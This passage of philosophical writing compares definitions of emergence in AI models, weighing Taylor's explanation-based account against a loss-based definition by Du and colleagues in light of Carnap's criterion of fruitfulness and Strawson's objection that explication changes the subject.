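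Taylor (2015), in *An explication of emergence*, defines something as emergent when a certain kind of scientific explanation of it is unavailable to an observer. This is close to how many people use the word, and it explains why two people with different knowledge can disagree about whether something is emergent. The definition seems less fruitful for forecasting, since knowing that nobody can explain something doesn't tell anyone what will happen next.

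Du and colleagues' definition, which uses a model's loss, serves that purpose better. It comes with the kind of regularity Carnap had in mind when he asked for fruitfulness. That regularity holds only for models trained on the same text, so the definition is a modest success compared with temperature.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from imprecise language and disappear when people state them more exactly. Who is right probably depends on the term. If someone replaced "conscious" with "able to report what one perceives", Chalmers could fairly say they had changed the subject. A definition of "emergent" based on loss also changes the subject if someone uses it to argue about consciousness, but not if they use it to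 forecast test scores.
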